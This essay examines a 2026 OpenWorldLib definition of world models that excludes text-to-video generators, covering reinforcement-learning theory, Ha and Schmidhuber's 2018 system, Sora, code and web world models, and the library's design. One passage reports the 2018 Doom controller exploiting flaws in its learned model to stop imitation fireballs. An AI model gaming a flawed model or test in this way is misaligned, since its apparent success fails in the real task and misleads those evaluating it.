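# The 2026 definition of world models that excludes text-to-video generators

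## What a world model is and how the term came to be disputed

In its oldest technical sense in artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. In April 2026, a team from Peking University, Kuaishou (the company behind the Kling video generator) and several other institutions proposed a definition with more conditions. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to be centred on perception, interact with its surroundings and have long-term memory. The definition excludes text-to-video generators, which turn a written prompt into a finished clip, and the team names OpenAI's Sora as the prominent example. The team also released open-source software under the same name, which runs many kinds of model through one interface.

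The term "world model" had no agreed meaning before the 2026 definition, as The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* pointed out, and it still has none. Understanding the dispute requires a little of the theory the term comes from.

### The loop between agent and environment

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's co-founded company World Labs, traces the technical meaning of "world model" to a diagram that reinforcement learning textbooks have used for decades. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

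When a driver backs a car into a parking space, the driver is the agent, a role that a robot or a piece of software could also fill. Turning the wheel and pressing the pedal are actions. They change the state, which is a complete description of the environment at one moment. Here the state includes the car's position and speed, where the neighbouring cars are, how wet the road is, and whether there is a low post behind the bumper. The driver never has the full state, only observations, which here are the view in the mirrors and the beeping of a sensor. The driver uses these to choose the next action, which changes the state and leads to new observations, and the cycle repeats.

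Suppose a post is too low to show in a driver's mirror. The view is the same with or without the post, so only a driver who noticed it on the way in can allow for it. This is why memory is relevant to world models. A practised driver can also predict roughly where the car will end up if the wheel turns left. A world model is a machine version of this ability to predict the result of an action before taking it.

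The formal name for the loop is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that observations do not fully reveal the state, and "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Zeng and colleagues start from three formulas that describe the loop. In these, $t$ counts time steps, $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $o$ the observation and $r$ the reward, a score for how well the agent is doing. The vertical bar means "given".

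- The state transition model, $p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)$, is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the present action. If the car stands here and the wheel goes left, where will the car be a moment later?
- The observation model, $p(o_t | s_t)$, is the probability of each possible observation, given the present state. If the car stands here, what will the mirror show?
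- The reward model, $r_t \sim p(r_t | s_t, a_t)$, gives the reward as a random draw whose odds depend on the present state and action. How good a move was it to turn left from there?

The transition and the reward depend on the action, but the observation model doesn't, since it only connects a state with its appearance. Researchers who build agents have mostly cared about the transition. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the Tsinghua University survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, explain that a world model in reinforcement learning consists of the transition and the reward function, and that designers usually write the reward by hand, which leaves the transition to be learned. The most direct way to learn it is to record what happened after many actions, have the model predict each next state, and adjust the model to reduce the average squared error, $\|s' - M_\theta(s,a)\|^2$,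 where $s'$ is the actual next state and $M_\theta(s,a)$ is the prediction. A planner can then try sequences of actions in the model, add up the predicted rewards over a chosen number of steps, and pick the best sequence before acting in the real environment.

Zeng and colleagues read the symbols more broadly than this. Their $s$ includes memory storage, and their $a$ covers outputs such as generated content as well as movements. A great many systems fit the formulas when actions are defined this broadly, and the team concedes that many tasks satisfy them formally without serving the purpose of a world model. Because the formulas alone are not enough to determine which systems are world models, the team adds a definition in words.

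### From Craik's small-scale models to recurrent networks

The idea of a world model dates back at least to Craik (1943). In *The Nature of Explanation*, Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed that thought works by modelling. In one of his examples, an engineer predicts whether a bridge will bear a train by translating the bridge into numbers, reasoning from those to other numbers, and translating the result back into a prediction about the bridge. Craik suspected that nervous systems do something similar. His original idea already included the agent's own actions. An organism with a "small-scale model" in its head, of outside reality and "of its own possible actions", could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

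Craik did not require a model to look like its object. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, yet it combines oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum follows the height of the tide. Craik also warned that every working model breaks down at some point, because it differs from the process it imitates.

Researchers carried the idea into neural networks in the late 1980s. In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described a pair of recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one time step to the next and can serve as a memory. The controller chose the actions. The model network took in the latest input and the controller's action and predicted the next input, including the signals of special "pain" and "pleasure" units. Unlike a real environment, the model was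 a neural network, so Schmidhuber could use calculus to trace predicted pain back through it and work out how to change each of the controller's weights to reduce the pain.

The experiments were small. In one, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart with no information about the speed of either, so it had to rely on what earlier inputs implied. Before learning, the pole fell after about 25 time steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000. But the best results came from a variant that replaced the learned network with hand-written equations for the cart and pole, so they are better evidence that a controller can be trained through a model than that the model can be learned. The term "world model" was in use by then. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) applied it to a neural model that their system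 built by interacting with an unknown environment, and they planned actions through a chain of such models.

### The 2018 system

Ding and colleagues credit Ha and Schmidhuber with reviving the term in *World Models* (2018), which describes an agent built from three parts and tested on two video games.

The vision part, V, is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame of the game into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the frame from that list. The list, called a latent representation, had 32 numbers for one game and 64 for the other.

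The memory part, M, is a recurrent network that estimates $P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t)$, the probability of each possible next code $z_{t+1}$ given the present action $a_t$, the present code $z_t$, and the network's running summary of the past, $h_t$. This is close to the state transition formula, but it uses compressed frames and a summary of the past in place of the state, which nobody can observe.

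The controller, C, is tiny. It multiplies $z$ and $h$ by a table of weights, adds a constant, and outputs an action. For the first game it had 867 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.3 million in V and 420,000 in M.

Ha and Schmidhuber first let an agent act at random for 10,000 rounds and recorded the frames and actions. They trained V on the frames, then M on the codes and the recorded actions. They trained C last, and it was the only part given information about the score. For C they used an evolutionary method that tries many settings of the weights and searches further around those that score well.

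The first game was a car race on randomly generated tracks, which counts as solved when an agent averages at least 900 points over 100 trials. With V's code alone, the controller averaged 632 and wobbled through the sharper corners. A somewhat larger controller, still without M, reached 788. Adding M's summary to the original small controller raised the average to 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. The memory network therefore helped more than the extra capacity in the controller did. The controller still learned in the real game, however, with M supplying useful features but not yet replacing the track.

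In the second game, a level of Doom, monsters shoot fireballs from across a room and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives. The level counts as solved at an average of 750, and a round ends at 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller without the real game. They had M predict both the next code and whether the agent would die at the next step. Since the reward in this game is survival, the death prediction served as a reward model, and M could run an imitation of the game by itself. The controller picks an action, M samples the next code from its predicted distribution, the controller receives that code as though it came from a real frame, and the round continues until M predicts death. M had learned to move the agent left when the controller chose left, and to stop the agent at the walls.

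Early attempts failed as Craik's warning would suggest. The controller learned to move in ways that kept the imitation monsters from firing or extinguished fireballs as they formed. The real game has no such loophole, which came from flaws in M, such as its failure to keep the number of monsters right. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. A setting called the temperature controls how random each draw from M's distribution is, and more randomness makes any particular flaw harder for the controller to exploit. The table gives the average survival in time steps for controllers they trained at five temperatures.

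| Temperature | Survival in M's imitation | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the imitation but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survives about 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the imitation, and well above the leaderboard's best score of 820. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber's conference version, repeats these figures.

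The 1,092 figure calls for some caution because it is the best result from five settings, and identifying it required testing each controller in the real game. Individual rounds also varied widely, with a spread of 556 steps around the average. Random play was enough to collect the training data, but Ha and Schmidhuber expected that in harder tasks an agent would have to explore, retrain its model and explore again. Even so, the experiment showed for one simple game that an agent can learn a skill entirely inside a learned model and then use it in the real game.

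### What a text-to-video generator takes in and puts out

Sora works differently from the user's side. According to OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the user ordinarily enters a written description of a scene. The program then fills a grid of patches with random noise, each patch representing a small area of the picture over a short time. OpenAI trained a network to recover clean patches from noisy ones, using the text as a guide. This network turns the noise into a compressed video, and a decoder converts that into pixels. The output is a finished clip of up to a minute. A user can also supply a still image to animate, or an existing video to edit or extend.

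Sora and the 2018 system both compress frames into latent codes, learn from recorded images without hand-written laws of physics, and draw their output from a learned distribution. OpenAI's report cites *World Models* among earlier generative models of video. The two systems differ in what input they take and when. M needs an action at every step and produces one step at a time, which forms a closed loop in which the agent's next action changes what it gets back. A text-to-video generator needs only a prompt at the start, and the size of the grid fixes the length of the clip before generation begins. Its task can be written as $p(o_1, \dots, o_T | \text{prompt})$, the probability of a whole sequence of observations given a description, with no term $a_t$ for an action at each step. A prompt can describe an action, such as a car turning left, but the user must decide on it beforehand and cannot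 look at the fortieth frame and then choose what happens in the forty-first.

A system can produce Sora-like video and still take actions as input. Google's Genie 3, for instance, generates frames in real time while a user steers. Sora is no longer available to the public. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the day the Sora website and app closed, and 24 September as the day developers' access ends. The argument about Sora continues, but it is now about that type of system.

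### The positions in the dispute

After OpenAI applied the phrase "world simulators" to a video generator, the older sense of "world model" faced serious competition. Ding and colleagues found the literature split over whether a world model is chiefly for understanding the world or for predicting its future. World Labs calls the term "overloaded" and notes that people now apply it to a video model whose flames are physically impossible, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly.

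Commercial interest has widened the range of meanings. 韦 (2026), in *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？*, reported for the *Beijing News* from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai that nearly every company defined the term to fit its own work. The chief scientist of Tencent, which supplies software for other firms' robots, stressed predicting the consequences of actions. A founder of the PhysX physics engine judged models by whether they obey physical law. An investor recalled a robotics company that explained its applications well at the start of the year and was talking about world models three months later.

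Marketing aside, four positions on world models have real arguments for them. Zeng and colleagues require a world model to have perception, interaction and long-term memory. OpenAI's report on Sora presents scaling up video generators as a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. LeCun (2026), the former Meta scientist who founded AMI Labs, wants a model that predicts the consequences of imagined actions. He wants it to predict abstract states and leave out details like the leaves on roadside trees, an example from Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The fourth position keeps the term broad and sorts the systems it covers. World Labs sorts them by output, while a team led by the researcher Zhu Jun ranks them on five levels of ability, in a scheme that appears in 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026).

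## The April 2026 definition and what it leaves out

The OpenWorldLib abstract defines a world model as a "model or framework centered on perception" that is capable of interaction, has long-term memory, and is meant for "understanding and predicting the complex world". The paper's introduction lists "action-conditioned simulation" instead of "interaction".

The two wordings do not cover the same systems. The abstract's term, interaction, can mean any exchange with the surroundings, so it includes a robot controller that turns camera images into arm movements, even though the controller may never predict what those movements will lead to. The introduction's term, action-conditioned simulation, requires a system to take a possible action as an input and predict what would follow, as in the state transition formula. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network M meets this requirement, unlike a controller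 that only chooses actions. The difference affects the team's own list of tasks, which includes vision-language-action models (VLAs). These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot or vehicle commands, and many of them only choose actions, so they fit the abstract's wording more easily than the introduction's.

### A level of capability

The team uses "world model" to name a level of capability, not an architecture. A recurrent network, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) or a system of several programs could qualify if it has the required abilities. This is why the definition covers a "model or framework".

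The team cites Bagel as an example of what this freedom allows. Bagel is an open model that uses the architecture of the Qwen language model and can both reason about images and generate them. The team takes it as a sign that a language model trained on internet data could be the base of a world model. The team also advises researchers to get all the necessary functions working before settling on a structure.

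The April definition describes capabilities, so it will not go out of date when architectures change. But capabilities come in degrees, and the definition sets no thresholds, such as how many kinds of input a system must handle or how long its memory must last. Two people could therefore apply it to the same system and disagree. The older technical sense is easier to test, because anyone can check whether a model takes in an action and outputs a predicted next state. The older sense also excludes the controller that uses the world model, while the April definition covers the whole system.

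The three formulas from reinforcement learning do not give the definition the precision it lacks, because the team reads their symbols so broadly that a chatbot can fit all three without predicting anything about its surroundings. The state can be the conversation so far, and the action can be the next word. The next state is then the conversation with that word added, so the transition formula holds with certainty. The observation is the text on the screen, and a user's rating can serve as the reward. The team could have narrowed the symbols so that an action counts only if something outside the model determines its result. It did not, so readers have to settle every disputed case from the definition's wording.

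### The position paper of February 2026

The definition grew out of a position paper that much of the same team had published two months earlier. In *Research on World Models Is Not Merely Injecting World Knowledge*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) objected to the common practice of fine-tuning a model for one task, such as image editing, on hand-picked examples that respect physical rules. The model gets better at that task, but it still does not explore its environment and learn from what it finds, as the team thinks world models were originally meant to do. The team counts Sora among the prominent examples of this practice.

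The paper illustrates the complaint with failures from several fields:

- Shown a picture of a hand with six fingers, a large model may still answer that there are five, because its training data outweighs what is in the image.
- An image editor makes the requested change but gets the light and shadows wrong.
- A generator of navigation videos loses objects when the camera moves away and comes back.
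- A generated 3D scene looks good as a whole, while its details are fragmented and distorted.
- A robot that imitates human movements injures a person because it cannot depart from its programmed motions.

These are single examples, and the pictures of robots and cars came from an internet search. They show that such failures happen, but not how often or whether they are becoming rarer. They also don't show that the team's remedy would work, since the team did not build or test a unified system. The paper's most direct support comes from image editing, where the team reports that systems combining a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) with an image generator represent scenes better than generators trained on curated data alone. That is a reason to combine two parts, but it is weaker support for the five-part framework the paper proposes.

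The first part of the framework, interaction, takes in text, images, video, sound and 3D shapes, and carries out commands ranging from "rotate" to a robot's motor signals. Reasoning then works on this input either as text, which people can check but which loses continuous physical detail, or directly on latent representations, which keep the detail but are harder to inspect. Memory must sort, link and compress past experience, and delete what is redundant. Multimodal generation produces video, sound or 3D scenes, both as output for people and to help the system predict what will happen. For example, a robot told to cross a room could generate the view it expects and use it to check its plan.

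The remaining part is the environment, real or simulated. Its inclusion is surprising because a world model in the older sense is a model of the environment. The February paper treats the environment as an integral part of the world model and calls for the system to generate its own varied training scenes instead of relying on the limited ones that people build by hand.

The paper also responds to two objections. The first is that specialised models are cheaper and often better at their own tasks. The team accepts this but replies that training data limits how well such models can perform in open-ended environments. The second is that a unified scheme might discourage variety in research. The team replies that it wants modules with agreed interfaces rather than one monolithic network. OpenWorldLib is an attempt to provide those interfaces.

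Between February and April, the definition went from five components to three conditions. It kept interaction and memory, and perception, previously part of interaction, became central. Reasoning, generation and environment building became modules of the software instead of parts of the definition. In February, the team criticized video generators for fitting patterns of pixels without learning the laws behind them, and for forgetting. Both problems could be fixed in better generators. The April definition instead excludes text-to-video generators because of what they take as input, so even a flawless one would not qualify.

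Bohan Zeng is the first author of both papers, and Wentao Zhang of Peking University is a corresponding author of both. The February paper lists three contributors, Yuanxing Zhang, Pengfei Wan and Xintao Wang, as members of the Kling team at Kuaishou, which sells the Kling video generator. All three also contributed to the April paper, and Yuanxing Zhang was one of its two project supervisors.

### The tasks the team includes

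The April paper names three central tasks. One is interactive video generation, in which a model predicts the next frames from earlier frames and a signal from the user, such as "forward", a camera rotation or a written instruction. The paper includes it because the video shows whether the model understands and remembers a scene, and because predicted frames can help with other tasks that unfold over time.

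In multimodal reasoning, a model answers questions about images, video or sound, such as where an object is or why something happened. A driver reversing towards a hidden post reasons this way when they hear a beep, see nothing in the mirror and conclude that something low is behind the car. The team argues that perception alone does not lead to a decision. Reasoning turns observations into explanations and plans, which the system can then use to generate video or control a robot.

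The third task is producing the movements themselves, which VLAs do. It is included because a robot arm has to connect the meaning of an instruction with the physics of the objects it handles.

3D reconstruction and simulation have a supporting role. The first turns pictures into explicit geometry, such as point clouds and depth maps, and the second lets objects move and collide by fixed rules. The team wants systems to be able to check a predicted action against actual coordinates. The Decoder explained that a simulator can strictly enforce physical rules, whereas plain video prediction produces a visual guess with no guarantee of consistency.

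Under the three conditions, most systems that perform these tasks would not be world models on their own. A model that answers a question about a photograph perceives, but it need not act or remember anything afterwards. VLAs perceive and act, but the February paper lists long-term memory among their limitations. A VLA resembles the 2018 system's controller, C, more than its predictive network, M, although some newer VLAs, such as LingBot-VA, predict future images as well as movements. Of these tasks, only interactive video generation closely matches the transition formula.

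The list makes better sense as a set of tasks that a complete world model should be able to do, with the definition applying to the system that does them. The exclusions can be read the same way. The wording quoted by The Decoder places text-to-video generation "outside the core tasks of world models". This does not by itself rule out Sora, because a system that generates video from text could still be a world model because of its other abilities.

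### The exclusions and their stated reasons

The table lists four excluded tasks, the team's reason for excluding each, and the part of the definition that the reason seems to be based on.

| Excluded task | The team's reason | Related part of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video generation | It takes in no complex perceptual input | Perception |
| Code generation | It does not concern the physical world | "The complex world", read as physical |
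| Web search | It does not concern the physical world | "The complex world", read as physical |
| Avatar video | It mainly serves entertainment | The purpose of understanding and predicting |

Only the first reason is based on one of the three conditions. The others are based on the closing words about purpose, which don't explicitly mention physics or entertainment.

### Text-to-video and the question of input

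The reason for excluding text-to-video generation is sound as long as the input is only text. The seven-word prompt "a car reverses into a parking space" contains no information about where the post stands, so the generator has to invent the post or leave it out. Perception poses nearly the opposite problem, because a camera delivers millions of numbers and the system has to work out which of them indicate a post. A model that never receives such input has not shown that it can do this.

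But Sora also accepted images and videos as prompts, as OpenAI's own report described. With $o$ for a frame and $T$ for the length of the clip, its three ways of working can be written as follows:

- From text alone: $p(o_1, \dots, o_T | \text{prompt})$.
- From a still image: $p(o_2, \dots, o_T | o_1, \text{prompt})$.
- From an existing video of $k$ frames: $p(o_{k+1}, \dots, o_T | o_1, \dots, o_k, \text{prompt})$.

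In the last case, the generator receives a sequence of observed frames, perhaps from a camera on the back of a car, and predicts how it continues. These frames are perceptual input in the same sense as those an interactive video generator receives, so the stated reason rules out only one of the three ways of using Sora.

The team could reply that it excluded a task, and that continuing a video is a different task. That would preserve the exclusion but make Sora a poor example of it. A better reply is that an agent keeps perceiving over time. The driver looks again after each turn of the wheel, while Sora received all its input frames before it began to generate. On this account, the generator's problem is that nothing it produces affects what it takes in next.

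The Decoder attributed the exclusion to the lack of a feedback loop with the real world, which differs slightly from the team's own reason, the lack of perceptual input. A generator that animates a photograph has perceptual input but no loop, while a text adventure game, in which the player types commands and reads what happens, has a loop but no perceptual input. The missing loop is the stronger reason for excluding Sora because it applies to all three of its modes. But it falls under the definition's interaction condition, and it raises the separate question of whether a world model must respond to actions at all.

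The team's own experiments make the boundary harder to draw. They include Wan-IT2V, a version of Alibaba's Wan generator that produces video from an image and text. The team found it capable of basic interactive generation, although weak on physical consistency. The team also counts written instructions among the signals that make video generation interactive, along with movement commands and camera rotations. An image with a written instruction therefore fits the team's description of the input, and Sora accepted that combination too. It is hard to see why Sora's image-and-text mode would not also count as basic interactive generation.

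A copy of the OpenWorldLib README on the software index Ecosyste.ms has a table of supported research directions "related to World Models". The table includes video generation, and its row for long videos lists Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Wan as representative models.

A library can use a video generator even if its developers don't consider the generator a world model. The definition allows a framework made of parts, and a generator could be the part that produces the images. A list in a README is also less strict than a definition in a paper. Still, the listing shows that the team does not use its definition to decide what belongs in the library. It is also consistent with the idea that the exclusion concerns text-to-video as a task, and that the model behind it may be useful in a larger system.

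### What the 2024 survey found about Sora

The April paper cites the survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* in connection with Sora. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), from the Beijing company GigaAI and other institutions, are more favourable to Sora in this survey than the citation suggests. In their chapter on video generation, they discuss OpenAI's examples, such as a painter whose strokes stay on the canvas, and conclude that Sora can predict the results of an action, an ability they call "well-aligned with the target of world models".

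A later chapter of the survey warns that "video generation is not synonymous with world models". It says a world model should be able to reason about cases that never occurred, such as what would have happened if a car had braked instead of swerving. It should also obey physical laws, but Sora still had trouble with fluids, though it had improved on pedestrians and rigid objects. A world model should also handle rare events such as accidents, which appear in few training examples. The survey adds that generation is slow, with unofficial reports of about an hour for a one-minute clip, and that good tests are lacking because the usual scores measure how a video looks, not whether its prediction is reasonable.

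None of these objections concerns the type of input. Zhu and colleagues come closest when they discuss autonomous driving, where they observe that the field emphasises generation conditioned on actions, such as steering and throttle, over generation from text. The survey supports the broad conclusion that generating video is not enough to make a world model, but it does not give the April team's reason. Most of its objections, like the complaints of February 2026, are ones that a better generator could meet. They are also judgements on the first Sora, which the survey's team knew mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

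UniPi, a robotics system in the survey, counts against excluding text-to-video generation altogether. It takes a text instruction, generates a video of the robot doing the task, and uses the video as the plan. The same kind of generation that produces clips for viewers can therefore be part of an agent. The April team could answer that the agent is the world model, or part of one, and the generator is only a component. That answer is consistent with a definition that applies to frameworks, but it means that no one can determine a generator's status by examining the generator alone.

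The Decoder placed the April team on LeCun's side because of the team's verdict on Sora, and contrasted it with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has presented the Veo video model as a step towards world models. But the team only partly agrees with LeCun. He wants models to predict abstract states and leave out visual detail, while the team includes interactive video generation among its central tasks and says that predicting whole frames keeps more information than predicting tokens, the small units in which language models process text.

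### A program that predicts programs

Code generation is the exclusion that fits the formulas worst, because of a model the April paper cites. *CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, introduces the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most language models learn code by predicting the next piece of text. Meta also trained this one on records of what programs do when they run.

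The team collected over 120 million Python functions and ran them on sample inputs, recording the program's local variables before and after each line. In these records, the action is the line that Python executes, and the observation is the local variables plus some information about where the program is in its execution. An ellipsis replaces the value of any variable that has not changed since the previous step.

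A three-line program shows how this works. Suppose a function consists of the lines in the left-hand column, and starts with no variables.

| Line executed (the action) | Local variables afterwards | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 2` | x is 2 | x: 2 |
| `y = x * 3` | x is 2, y is 6 | x: …, y: 6 |
| `x = x + y` | x is 8, y is 6 | x: 8, y: … |

At the second line, the present state $s_t$ is "x is 2" and the action $a_t$ is `y = x * 3`. The model has to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$, in which x is still 2 and y is 6. A perfect model would give that state a probability $p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)$ of 1. The prediction is action-conditioned, meaning that it depends on the action. If the action changes to `y = x * 5`, the model should predict that y is 10, and the third line then makes x 12 instead of 8.

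The third line also requires some memory. The latest record gives y as 6 but has only an ellipsis for x, so the model must look back one step to find the 2. In a longer program it might have to look back hundreds of steps. The model can look back over up to about 131,000 tokens.

The state in these records is incomplete because Meta's team left out global variables, which other parts of a program can change, and side effects such as writing to a file. If a line reads a global variable, the local variables alone do not determine what happens next, so the model has only a partial observation of the real state.

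In a simple trace no agent chooses the actions, because the program fixes which line comes next. Meta's second kind of training data does include an agent, with 3 million records of a language model trying to fix bugs or supply missing code. The actions are edits and typed commands, the observations are the computer's responses, and Meta trained its own model to predict both. That model scored 94.3% on CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what a function will return for a given input, which suggests that it learned a good deal about what code does. *CWM* reports what it calls early evidence that such predictions also help in *writing* code. The model's strong coding scores do not isolate this effect, because its training also included large amounts of ordinary code, mathematics and reinforcement learning.

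The best defence of the exclusion starts by distinguishing writing code from predicting how it will run. A model can write a program on request, as in ordinary code generation, without making that prediction. The April team is right that this is not a world model. The Code World Model both writes programs and predicts how they will run, and the argument is about the prediction.

For that, the team would have to rely on its stated reason, that code has no physical world. The history of the term makes this difficult, because the car race and the Doom level of 2018 were also computer programs, with no actual car or fireball. The April team's own examples include Matrix-Game and Hunyuan-GameCraft, which generate interactive video of game worlds. "Physical" therefore has to mean something like a world of objects in space that a system perceives through images or other senses, rather than an environment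 made of matter.

On that reading, the Code World Model does fall outside the definition, because its input is exact text and it never has to work out from noisy or ambiguous signals that x is 2. This is a better reason than the stated one, and it rests on the perception condition already in the definition. But it also means that a model could correctly predict the result of every action in its environment and still not count as a world model, which would have seemed odd to anyone using the term in its older sense.

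### Web search and simulated websites

Excluding web search is reasonable if the term means finding pages that match a query, because such a search doesn't predict what an action would change. But researchers who build web agents, which click and type on websites, use world models in the older sense. The state is the current page, the action is a click, and the model predicts the next page. This prediction is useful before an agent presses "confirm order", since the agent may be unable to undo the purchase.

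*WebSynthesis* (2025) describes a model that learns to generate the next page in detail, including its underlying structure, so that an agent can practise on a virtual website. It notes that a weakness of earlier systems of this kind is their heavy dependence on how realistic the simulated pages are. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the effects of actions, and draws on that model's knowledge of those effects when proposing plans. Both systems fit the transition formula as well as the Code World Model does.

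The work that the April paper cites next to "web search" is of another kind again, and does not concern search at all. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, build persistent imaginary places out of ordinary web code and a language model. One is a galaxy in which a visitor travels between planets. They divide the state of such a world into a physics layer $S^{\phi}$, which contains facts like positions and possessions, and an imagination layer $S^{\psi}$, which contains descriptions and dialogue. An action changes the world in two steps:

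$$S_{t+1}^{\phi} = f_{\text{code}}(S_t^{\phi}, a_t), \qquad S_{t+1}^{\psi} \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot | S_{t+1}^{\phi})$$

In the first step, fixed code computes the new facts from the old facts and the action. If a door is locked, the code keeps the visitor out regardless of what the language model writes. In the second step, the language model $\pi_\theta$ writes a description that depends only on the new facts. The first step serves as a state transition model, except that people wrote the code, so no model had to learn it. The second step closely resembles an observation model, since it turns a state into what the visitor reads.

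These worlds also have a simple substitute for memory. The code converts a planet's coordinates into a number, and that number fixes the random choices the language model makes in describing the planet. A visitor who leaves and returns finds the same place, although nobody stored the description. This preserves the planet only as it was first generated, so a tree the visitor cuts down will be missing later only if the physics layer has recorded the change.

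A web world of this kind meets two of the three conditions, because it responds to actions and stays consistent over time, but it perceives nothing. A simulated web page is similar when it reaches the agent as clean text. The lack of perception is again a better reason for the April team to exclude these systems than the lack of a physical world. That reason would not apply if the agent looked at screenshots, because its model would have to interpret images and predict how they change after a click. The model would then be excluded only because a website is not physical.

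### Avatar video and the role of purpose

Avatar video shows a person or character speaking, usually in time with a recorded or live voice. The team excludes it because it is mainly for entertainment and contributes little to understanding the physical world. None of the three conditions concerns entertainment, though, and a system built for it might still partly meet them. For example, a live avatar continuously takes in sound, changes its face in response, and has to keep the same appearance over a long conversation.

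The included systems differ from the excluded ones in how much of the surroundings the model must predict. A game-video generator has to predict what comes into view when the player turns left and whether a wall blocks the way. An avatar generator has to predict only how lips and a head move with speech, which is a small piece of the physical world. Entertainment also doesn't separate the two groups, since people play games for entertainment and the team's list includes game-video generators.

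The team's best reply is that purpose was part of the definition from the start. A world model exists "for understanding and predicting the complex world", and a talking face needs little understanding or prediction. On this reading, the closing phrase is a fourth condition and needs its own test. The developer's intention would be a poor test, because the same avatar software could present a comedy sketch or guide a customer through a bank's website. The second use is not entertainment, yet the model would predict no more about its surroundings than in the first.

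## How OpenWorldLib works and what its tests showed

OpenWorldLib runs models that other researchers have trained, and Zeng and colleagues propose no new training method with it. Research groups release their models with different installation steps, command names and output formats, so anyone comparing two video generators has to learn two sets of conventions. The repository aims to make calls to existing world-model code more consistent and to gather open research in one place, according to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms.

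OpenWorldLib wraps each model in an adapter, which is code that translates between the library's conventions and the model's own. The models stay separate and share no weights.

### The modules

Data enters through the Operator, which checks it and puts it into a standard form. The Operator for Hunyuan-GameCraft, Tencent's generator of game-like video, accepts commands for four directions of movement and four camera rotations. It checks each command against this list and translates it into the model's vocabulary. For example, "forward" becomes "w", the key for moving forward in many computer games. The Operator also crops and resizes the input image, rescales the pixel values and encodes the result as a latent representation.

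The Memory module has four basic functions. "Record" stores an input or a result, "select" retrieves what is relevant to the current turn, "compress" removes redundancy, and "manage" updates, merges or deletes old entries. The 8 May 2026 version of the code adds a function that converts the selected entries into a form a model can read. In the shared template these functions are only placeholders, and each kind of memory needs its own working version. One model's Memory module could therefore keep a long history while another's keeps only the last frame.

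Three modules do the main computation, and the task determines which of them runs. The reasoning module takes text, images, sound or video and usually returns text. The synthesis module produces video, images, sound or robot movements. With LingBot-VA, for example, it turns camera images and an instruction into a series of actions, with 16 actions for every predicted frame. Each action is a list of 30 numbers.

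Representation returns explicit geometry. One of its models, VGGT, estimates the camera's position and lens settings from ordinary images, along with a depth map, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The library can then turn the depth map into points in space. For a pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ with depth $d$, the position relative to the camera is

$$x = \frac{(u - c_u)\,d}{f}, \qquad y = \frac{(v - c_v)\,d}{f}, \qquad z = d$$

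where $(c_u, c_v)$ is the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the focal length is 500 pixels and a chair leg appears 250 columns to the right of the centre at a depth of 2 metres, the leg is $250 \times 2 / 500 = 1$ metre to the right. A rotation and a shift then convert this into the coordinates of the room.

The Pipeline loads the models, passes data between the other modules and returns the result. Users normally work with the Pipeline, which calls the other modules for them.

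### Single calls and streaming

A Pipeline can run in two ways. A single call takes an input $x$ and a command $a$ and returns an output, $y = F(x, a)$. The `stream()` mode is for a session of several turns. The diagram on OpenWorldLib's GitHub page shows it retrieving context from memory, making a call and recording the result:

$$m_t = \text{select}(M_t), \qquad y_t = F(x_t, a_t, m_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \text{record}(M_t, y_t)$$

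Here $M_t$ is everything in memory at turn $t$, and $m_t$ is the part the model receives. In the diagram, only `stream()` uses the Memory module, so a single call can show perception and a response to a command, but not the long-term memory the team's definition also requires.

A user can put several commands into a single call, such as "forward" followed by "turn left". The model then generates the whole movement, but the user has to choose both commands before seeing any of it, as with a written prompt. In a stream, the user can see the result of "forward" before deciding where to turn.

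### An example with two commands

Suppose a user gives the Hunyuan-GameCraft pipeline a photograph of a room, taken from the doorway, and enters "forward". After watching the result, the user enters "turn left". The table shows how the data moves through both turns of the stream.

| Step | Turn 1: "forward" | Turn 2: "turn left" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, select | Has nothing to return yet | Returns context from the first turn |
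| Operator | Receives the photograph and `forward`; returns the encoded photograph and `w` | Receives `camera_l`; returns `left_rot` |
| Synthesis | Receives the encoded photograph and `w`; returns a video of the camera moving into the room | Receives the context and `left_rot`; returns a video of the camera turning left from its new position |
| Memory, record | Stores the result of the first turn | Adds the result of the second |

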